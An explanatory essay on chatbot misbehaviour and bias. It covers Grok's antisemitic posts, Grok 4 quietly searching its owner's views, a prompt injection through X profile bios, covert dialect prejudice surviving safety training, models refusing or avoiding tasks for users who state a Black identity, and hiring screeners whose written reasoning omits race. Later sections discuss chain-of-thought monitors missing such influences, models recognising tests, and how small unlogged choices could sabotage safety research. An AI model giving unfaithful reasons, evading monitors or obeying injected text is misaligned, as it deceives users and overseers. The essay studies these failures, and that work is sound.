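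Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing about the praise of Hitler, but Medlock's reading fits the answer about Democrats well. Only the outputs that xAI did not want count as a narrow failure, and outsiders have to guess which ones those were.

The three diagnoses are compatible. Musk's politics explain why someone at xAI would write a line about offending the politically correct, careless engineering explains how that line reached the public account, and the model's poor grasp of the line's limits explains why it praised Hitler.

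### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's launch, observers were again guessing at xAI's intentions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched X for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

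Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended Grok to search for Musk's views. He got it to reproduce its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk's opinions. When he replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", the model ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. His best guess was that Grok had information that it came from xAI and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion it searched for his.

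xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. It also reported a second fault, in which Grok 4, asked for its surname, searched the internet because it had none, found the viral jokes and answered "MechaHitler". The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

This is a clearer case of unintended behaviour than the Hitler posts, because no instruction encouraged it. But a chatbot that checks its owner's views on political questions without telling users would be a serious problem even if the owner were happy with it.

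### Lack of control, or a choice

MIRI's memo gives a simpler account, in which xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and Grok became MechaHitler. The memo omits the old instructions, which matters because the published line alone was probably not enough to cause the episode. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior, and Willison found the same line in Grok 4's prompt three days after the Hitler posts.

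What happened next supports MIRI's argument better. Musk could not fix the problem with the system prompt and said that it lay in the foundation model. The line about his opinions was another patch for a fault that xAI had discovered only after release. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus, who is generally sceptical of extinction scenarios, also concluded from xAI's explanation that its main method of alignment was trial and error.

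Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told 80,000 Hours that nobody can open up a model and find the line of code that makes it threaten a reporter. xAI found three lines in Grok's prompt that led it to praise Hitler, but the company could not look inside the model to see why those lines had that effect.

MIRI's account does not explain why this happened at xAI in particular. Other companies grow their models in much the same way, and Marcus noted that most other major models did not praise Hitler, at least without much more determined jailbreaking. Critics of xAI attributed the difference to how Musk ran the company. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI had published no safety research by the time of the incident, seemed to have two dedicated safety researchers, and released Grok 4 within about a week of its final training run. The monitoring team it had promised in May evidently missed the change overnight.

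Rosen, Lankford and other members of Congress asked the company what tests it had run before each update and whether it planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

Other critics focused more on the owner's influence than on carelessness. After the May scandal, Platformer concluded that models ultimately "express what their creators tell them to". It quoted the writer Max Read, who argued that if an AI's makers know how to control it, people should be as suspicious of it as they are of a newspaper or cable channel. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation a "flimsy excuse" and traced the July posts to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model.

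Platformer's conclusion fits the events of May much better than those of July, when Grok said many things its creators had not told it to say. But the critics are right that the technology alone does not explain the episode. MIRI explains why any chatbot might fail like this, while the critics explain why Grok in particular did. Marcus combined the two accounts, worrying about a reckless and very powerful person with poor control over his AI. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity to about 3 per cent.

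A week after the Hitler posts, the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI. A company's failure to test a chatbot properly matters more if its models will also be used in defence, which gives the continuity view some support. But this does not show that Grok was close to escaping anyone's control, since xAI switched off its replies in an afternoon.

### Tay and Gemini

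X users quickly compared Grok to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay was supposed to talk like a teenage girl and learn from the people it talked to. Within a day, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised.

Tay went wrong without any political instruction because strangers could shape its replies. The old instruction to reflect the tone of each post gave strangers similar influence over Grok. Today's chatbots are far more capable than Tay, but greater capability had not removed this weakness. But the precedent also supports the charge that xAI was careless, since it could have learned from what users did to Tay nine years earlier.

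In February 2024, Google's Gemini had the opposite political problem when it generated pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers. These apparently resulted from an attempt to make its pictures less biased, which is sensible for a request such as "a doctor", for which a model might otherwise draw only white men. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

Both Grok and Google's model overshot what their developers intended, which suggests that such failures can happen without Musk's politics. The symptom view predicts them. But if Google did not foresee requests for historical scenes, better testing would have caught the mistake without any advance in alignment.

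### What xAI changed, and what happened in 2026

xAI said that it had removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now asked for empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. It told Grok to treat X users as biased, as well as the media. It also allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a one-sided or one-word answer to a political question. In August 2025, the company published a safety report on Grok 4, with tests by outside evaluators including the British government.

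Grok's next major scandal came around the turn of the year, when users got it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Masnick and Bode's *Grok stories* recounts that Musk joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini and called the result "perfect". After reports that users were doing this to children, he said that people who made illegal content would face consequences. xAI restricted image generation to paying users in January 2026, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such pictures were still on the platform.

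This scandal supports the critics who emphasize who owns AI systems, because Grok produced what users asked for and xAI could have switched the feature off at any time.

An incident in August 2026 was more like MechaHitler. Grok posted a false accusation against Musk and called for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, an outsider gets a model to follow instructions hidden in material it reads. IBTimes UK had reported three days earlier that users had exploited the short biographies on X profiles to do this. Thirteen months after xAI said it had rebuilt the system to prevent abuse, outsiders could still manipulate what Grok posted. Because the target this time was Musk, Grok's owner, nobody could plausibly argue that he had wanted it.

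In November, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Grok had publicly criticised Musk for his friendly contact with a Nazi on X. Either xAI had stopped trying to make Grok's outputs match Musk's views, or it was still failing to do so.

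## Racial bias that survives safety training

Anyone who saw Grok's posts about Hitler could recognise the prejudice in them. Prejudice is harder to find when a model never names the group it disfavours. For example, an employer might ask a model to rate applicants from samples of their writing, and the model might mark some of them down for their dialect without mentioning race.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of prejudice. They distinguished overt bias, which a model shows when a prompt names a racial group, from covert bias, shown when the prompt only implies one. To imply race, they used African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Some researchers call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language.

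### One message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long played people recordings of speakers in two dialects and asked what kind of person is talking. Listeners identify speakers of African American English as Black more often than chance, and attach racial stereotypes to them. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to written text, using 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

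They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that a model gave to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". From these probabilities they calculated an association score for each adjective *x*, using a formula they set out in the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024):

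*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ *p*(*x* | tweet *i* in African American English) / *p*(*x* | tweet *i* in standard English) ]

Here *n* is the number of pairs of tweets. A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English, and a negative score means the reverse. Because the formula compares the same adjective in both dialects, a word being common doesn't raise its score.

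Suppose there are only two pairs of tweets. In the first pair, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.006 after the African American English version and 0.003 after the standard English version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. In the second pair, the probability is 0.004 after both versions, so the logarithm is 0. The score for "lazy" is the average of the two logarithms, about 0.35. If "brilliant" has the same probabilities with the dialects swapped, its score is about −0.35.

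Hofmann and colleagues also ran the experiment on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This comparison is less rigorous but more realistic, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. When a prompt named Black people, GPT-4's top five words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt used the dialect without naming Black people, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

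The models' covert stereotypes were closest to those that people reported in 1933, and Hofmann and colleagues describe them as more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the people in those studies knew they were answering a question about race and were not given the dialect test.

Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against messy text adequately explained the results. They tested these explanations using other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with added noise.

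### Jobs and verdicts

The same method works with occupations in place of adjectives. Across 84 occupations, the models were on average slightly less likely to link a speaker of African American English with a job. The jobs they linked least with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, and those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard.

Jobs that the models linked more strongly to African American English also tended to have lower prestige. But this finding comes mainly from older models without human-feedback training. In GPT-3.5 the relationship was weak and not statistically significant, and OpenAI did not give outsiders enough access to GPT-4's probabilities to run the test.

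Hofmann and colleagues then set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was one of the tweets, none of which concerned a crime. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced the defendant to death rather than life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

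The absolute rates mean little, because a model may favour the word "convicted" whatever the evidence. Hofmann and colleagues therefore adjusted each probability for how likely the word was without any tweet. The important result is the difference between the dialects, since only the dialect changed within each pair of translated tweets.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, all now obsolete, from versions of GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through RLHF. To estimate its effect, they compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had not.

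They measured the strength of the stereotypes by taking the average score of the adjectives that people linked with African Americans in 1933 and subtracting the average for all the other adjectives. In the example above, if "lazy" were the only stereotypical adjective and "brilliant" the only other one, the strength would be 0.35 − (−0.35), or about 0.7. They also rated how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

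| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Favourability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |

Overt bias fell sharply, but covert bias barely changed. The test used only one pair of models and nine prompts, so it could have missed a small change in covert bias, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the change in overt bias. Larger models also showed less overt and more covert prejudice than smaller ones, although they processed the dialect better.

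Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about overt racism, so they filter it out of the training text and have raters mark it down. But common datasets for human-feedback training contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* quotes Kalluri as saying that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and had improved only where people had criticised them.

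Developers had not tried to remove this prejudice, whereas OpenAI tried hard to prevent racist answers from ChatGPT in 2022 and failed. The prejudice's survival is therefore evidence about how far training generalises, not evidence that developers couldn't remove it. Training a chatbot not to praise racism also made it less likely to praise sexism, but it did not stop models from rating a person as lazy for writing "I be so happy".

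### A model that reads "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that safety training could apparently make covert bias worse. They compared the base model of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe. In an explicit prompt, they asked how far the model agreed that "black" was related to, say, "revolver". In an implicit prompt, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

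Safety training cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. On the implicit prompts, the base model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1 per cent of the time and the safety-trained model did so 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random matching.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model. They copied its activity at the words "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the safety-trained model, the copied activity pushed the answer towards colour almost exactly as much as when the original prompt stated that the words were colours. In the base model, it favoured neither answer by much. Sun and colleagues concluded that the trained model often did not represent race in ambiguous prompts,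 so those prompts did not trigger whatever it had learned about avoiding racist answers.

They tried to reduce the bias by making the model more aware of race. They fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 examples, each pairing an ambiguous use of "black" and "white" with a sample answer that treated the words as referring to race. Biased matching fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent. Biased answers to explicit questions also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent, when they changed only the early layers. Changing every layer cut them to 0.5 per cent, but the model then often failed to give a proper answer.

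Whether the original result shows racial prejudice is debatable. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. If the model is treating "black" as a colour, the word's link with guilt may come more from phrases such as "black mark" than from associations with Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the safety-trained model chose the biased pairing only 38.5 per cent of the time. The experiment is better evidence that the effect of safety training can depend on how a model interprets a single word.

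It is unclear whether this explanation extends to dialect. If models were biased because they fail to notice whose dialect they are reading, naming the dialect should help. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested this on three models that rated tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The label somewhat reduced the bias in two of the three models when they rated one tweet at a time, but it increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when they rated both dialect versions of a tweet side by side. The label named the dialect but not race, so this is not a direct test of the fix that worked on Llama.

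### How safety training can add prejudice

Safety training has so far mostly failed to remove prejudice already in the training text, and it can also introduce prejudice if the reward model used in RLHF is biased. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used a rule-based program to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and repeated the test. The reward models picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

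Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model correctly ranked a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN, but it reversed the ranking when the request was in African American English. Another ranked a sympathetic and useful answer highest when the user asked in standard English where to have a sick dog put down, but ranked a refusal highest when the question was in African American English.

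All 17 also scored the converted answers lower, and they gave higher scores to replies in standard English even when the user had written in African American English. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect. This may suit some users. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of the dialect preferred a chatbot that used standard English.

The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker than these results suggest. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine of the reward models scored African American English higher, six scored standard English higher and two showed no significant difference. The models may have given the converted text lower scores because it was awkward. However, the human texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models do not normally score.

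Prejudice can also come from training a model to be careful about race. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to complete sentences on subjects such as politics and religion. Some requests stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but used African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

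Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. Few of these failures were outright refusals. Usually Gemma asked for the full prompt or otherwise avoided the task. Qwen never refused, so not all models have this problem.

In Haq and Saldías's tests, Gemma avoided the task 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the request was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no stated identity. These counts suggest that stating an identity, especially a Black one, caused the avoidance. Haq and Saldías call the much lower failure rate for dialect users a "dialect jailbreak", but the dialect didn't bypass any safeguard that a plain request would have triggered.

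They blame safety training that reacts to explicit words about identity. This is plausible, but they did not test Gemma before its safety training, and a model given half a sentence might ask for the full prompt anyway. Whatever the cause, changing "white" to "Black" made the service worse. Many chatbots now store facts about their users, so someone who mentioned their race once could get worse answers for months without knowing why.

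The filters that developers use to clean training text can contribute to racial bias. Research cited by Haq and Saldías found that these filters disproportionately remove African American English, and that the dialect makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. A model then has little ordinary writing in the dialect to learn from.

### Newer models

Dialect bias persisted after GPT-4. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 models rated writers of African American English as less intelligent than writers of standard English, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The difference in ratings was statistically significant in 11 models for intelligence and in 14 for employability. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme, put the probability of imprisonment at 0.22 for writers of African American English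 and at zero for writers of standard English.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) replicated the dialect experiment on a small scale in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and for 8 of the 15 standard English equivalents. Some pairs differ in more than dialect. For instance, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which is also less formal. Instructions to check whether a judgement depended on dialect reduced Claude Haiku's bias.

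The most encouraging result comes from *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test that implies a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. Three commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, showed almost no bias in either direction. But the test does not use dialect, so a model could pass it and still rate people lower for their grammar. None of these studies covers the models released since September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

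Training may also change a stereotype's tone without changing its content. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models that wrote in the dialect still produced stereotypes about how African Americans grow up, but their texts had a more positive tone than texts written by people.

### Is covert bias like a hidden goal?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions. This is the symptom view applied to race, and it resembles a common fear about control: that a developer might train a model to give reassuring answers about human oversight without changing what it would do if it had a chance to escape it.

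In both cases, a developer who tests only what the training targeted will get a misleadingly good result. Hofmann and colleagues warned that companies could see overt prejudice fall and wrongly conclude that they had solved racism in their models. A company that asked its model about its intentions and trained it on the answers could likewise wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem of loss of control.

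Attempts to repair the bias give some further support to the symptom view. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings as its translation. The fine-tuning narrowed the gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When the model compared two tweets directly, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, so the correction did not carry over even to a slightly different way of asking the same question. Sun and colleagues had more success with a repair based on the model's internal workings, which suggests that developers can do more than suppress one output at a time.

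The analogy does not extend to hiding. GPT-2 had the same kind of covert stereotypes as GPT-4, although nobody had trained it to be polite and it had no reason to hide anything. GPT-4 differed in that training had improved its answers about race. Hofmann and colleagues wrote in their preprint that human feedback teaches models to "conceal" their racism, but the version in *Nature* uses "obscure", which fits their evidence better.

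Llama's behaviour alone cannot rule out concealment, because a model that was hiding a prejudice would also recognise questions that were obviously about race and give fewer biased answers to them. Evidence from inside the model is more informative because it shows that, where the bias was strongest, Llama was mostly representing a colour. A model that does not register race can't be hiding an opinion about it. Sun and colleagues warn against treating the model's blindness to race as if it had human motives.

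Explaining the associations doesn't require a plan or goal either. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to much simpler programs that represent a word only by the words that appear near it in ordinary text. These programs show associations like those psychologists find in people, yet nobody thinks they have goals. Nothing in the dialect experiments resembles the long-term planning that a severe loss of control would require.

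A model's covert and overt stereotypes are both probabilities that it assigns to words after different prompts, so it is also misleading to call the covert ones its real opinion and the overt ones a mask. The covert ones matter more to an employer who uses a model to screen writing samples, because they affect the decision.

A closer parallel to a hidden goal would be a model that internally represents an applicant's race and uses it in its decision, but leaves it out of its stated reasons. Researchers have looked for this by changing the names on résumés.

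## Safety tools tested on biased hiring decisions

Casper argued in 2022 that work on present harms would produce tools for later dangers, but he and Christiano had mostly hypothetical examples to discuss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested two such tools on models that screened job applicants. Safety researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and to correct it by editing the model's internal activity. Reading the reasoning revealed none of the bias in the hiring decisions, but editing the internal activity removed nearly all of it.

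### Bias that returned with a company's name

Karvonen and Marks gave models the résumés of IT workers and asked them whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, so a fair screener would give every version of a résumé the same answer. The design comes from economics, where a 2004 experiment found that American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 per cent more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

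Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's experiment included one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them. When the prompts gave only a bare description of the task, these instructions seemed to work, and gaps in interview rates stayed close to zero.

Then the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The bias came back, even though the instructions were still there. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap in these commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top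 10 per cent of candidates. The largest gaps were about 12 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, though they had suspected those passages were the cause.

Other studies have found gaps in the same direction. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. However, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which a résumé search tool favoured white names in 85 per cent of comparisons.

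The bias seems to come largely from the training meant to make models helpful and safe. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten base models with versions that had this training. The training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates roughly fivefold. Part of this increase is less alarming because the base models barely responded to anything in an application, and the training also made qualifications count three to five times as much. But it more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one model family with fully open training data, there were a third fewer safety examples advocating equality for disabled people than for women, and the gap with examples about race was even larger.

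It is therefore debatable whether developers failed to get what they wanted. A company might prefer a small bias towards women and Black applicants to a bias against them, which would cause a worse scandal. That preference would not explain the disability penalty, though, and the operator in Karvonen and Marks's experiment had asked for no bias at all.

The gaps may be shrinking. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons. However, its prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic details to theirs.

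### Neutralising race inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which many concepts correspond roughly to directions. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions for race and gender, then removed the differences along them:

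1. They ran short invented scenarios through the model, some about white people and some about Black people, and averaged each group's activations at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They divided each number in it by how much that number usually varied, so that erratic ones did not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction *u*.
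3. They measured how far each group's average lay along *u*, and called the midpoint *b*.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

*v*·*u* is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the white average is at 4 and the Black average is at 2, so *b* is 3. The edit moves a résumé at 4.3 down by 1.3 and one at 1.8 up by 1.2, so both end up at 3. Nothing perpendicular to *u* changes. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits at every token in every layer. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

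The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on résumés without names, to which the researchers had added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference. Colleges differ in more than race, but a direction derived from unrelated scenarios about race would probably not remove a preference based on, say, prestige.

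The table shows how the edit affected the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of all candidates they accepted when the prompt included realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
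| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little ability. Gemma 3 12B lost almost four points, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but closing gaps of at most 12 points should not raise the overall rate that much. The edit probably changed how this model rated applicants in general.

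The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. They compared it with prompting but not with fine-tuning, which might have worked just as well.

### Attempts to use the method elsewhere

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly by late 2026, and results from related work are mixed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt that used a different method to find how two small models represent race. It removed only about half the bias and generalised poorly to new prompt formats.

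Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used a similar direction for the opposite purpose. They had Gemma 3 12B assess 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and it approved about 27 per cent of both white and Black applicants. Inside the model, the names still produced a difference that grew from layer to layer. When the researchers strongly pushed the model's activations for approved white applicants towards the Black average, almost all the approvals became rejections. Pushing the activations for rejected Black applicants towards the white average changed few decisions.

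The pushes that worked were often many times larger than the natural difference between the groups, so they show that race could affect the model's decisions, but not that it normally did. The results also varied between models. In Qwen 2.5, decisions about Black applicants were easier to change, and in Llama 3.1 the method did not reliably change decisions.

Tripathy and Buckmann also made Gemma discriminate by training fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion parameters. A lender who wanted to reject Black applicants could do the same.

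Editing activations works less well when the model has to write rather than answer yes or no. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a cruder version of the method, which adds a direction at a single layer of a small Gemma model. When asked to counter the stereotype "Boys are careless", the model produced "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which no longer singles out boys but extends the criticism to everyone.

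### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They looked only at settings where the decisions were significantly biased, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

Most of these explanations were only a sentence or two long, which left little room to acknowledge bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning was much longer. The researchers examined it for the 63 résumés on which the model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and neither ever appeared as a factor. In one case, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, with the stated reason that 20 years of experience outweighed a mostly military background and a poorly formatted résumé. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and the stated reasons were the background and the formatting.

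Researchers already knew that such explanations could be unfaithful, meaning that they leave out what determined the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave other reasons for their choices. The same fault appeared in the hiring experiment without a planted hint, on a task that companies already give to models.

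Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, confirmed it on seven models. They tested hiring, loans and university admissions, and counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the relevant factor in at most 30 per cent of the cases where that factor changed the decision. In hiring, they found unmentioned biases of 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. In loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often than members of majority religions. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

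Some models do mention demographics. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' probable race, sometimes only to call it irrelevant. For one racial factor, it did so in 67.5 per cent of responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) also gives an example in which a Qwen model's reasoning openly showed gender bias. But the same study found that reasoning created about five times as many new biased decisions as it removed, so a model that reveals more of its bias is not necessarily fairer.

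Having a person make the final decision may do little to prevent biased hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI. They followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, even when it was moderately biased.

### Reading an advanced system's reasoning

Many safety researchers hope to supervise more capable systems by reading their reasoning, the method that failed here. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reasoning in human language gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but they warn that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to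 monitor* that several of the properties this monitoring depends on were already weakening.

The hiring results are a reason for caution about monitoring a model's written reasoning, but they do not refute the approach. A model can compare a résumé with a job while producing a single word, so it can be biased without writing down any reasoning. Escaping from a company's computers might be too complicated to do without written steps, which a monitor could read. Karvonen and Marks similarly distinguish demanding tasks, which require a model to reason in writing, from easy ones, for which it can produce a plausible justification afterwards.

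Some dangerous behaviour would be more like screening résumés. A model helping with safety research could sabotage it by choosing slightly worse settings for an experiment or ignoring a promising result. Each choice would be small and easy to justify, and none would require a written plan.

The edit's success is good evidence that information about race and gender affected the models' decisions, and their reasoning left this out. This is closer to a hidden goal than anything in the dialect experiments, but the results do not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The omission could come from a learned habit of writing about qualifications. In either case, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the influence of race and gender.

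### Do the tools transfer?

The editing method is good evidence for the continuity view because it has moved between the two fields more than once. Early bias researchers developed ways to erase protected attributes such as gender from a model's representations. Safety researchers later used related methods to study why models refuse harmful requests, and Karvonen and Marks took their version of the edit from that work.

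Reward models are another safety tool that researchers have applied to bias. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score how fair a model's reasoning is, so that a system can give less weight to biased reasoning when it makes a decision. But this can only help with bias that leaves some trace in the reasoning, and Karvonen and Marks found no such trace.

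When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. That may not be why they ranked the copies equal, since they also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But an employer can't learn from such an audit how a model treats applicants who differ in other ways, and safety researchers have the same difficulty with models that recognise their tests.

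The most serious obstacle to using the edit on a dangerous goal is that nobody can collect labelled examples of a goal nobody has thought of. Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for, so they could label scenarios by race, compare the two groups and measure whether the gap closed. A résumé screener can also do without a representation of race, but a model with no representation of deception could not warn a user about a scam, so developers could not safely erase that concept even if they found it.

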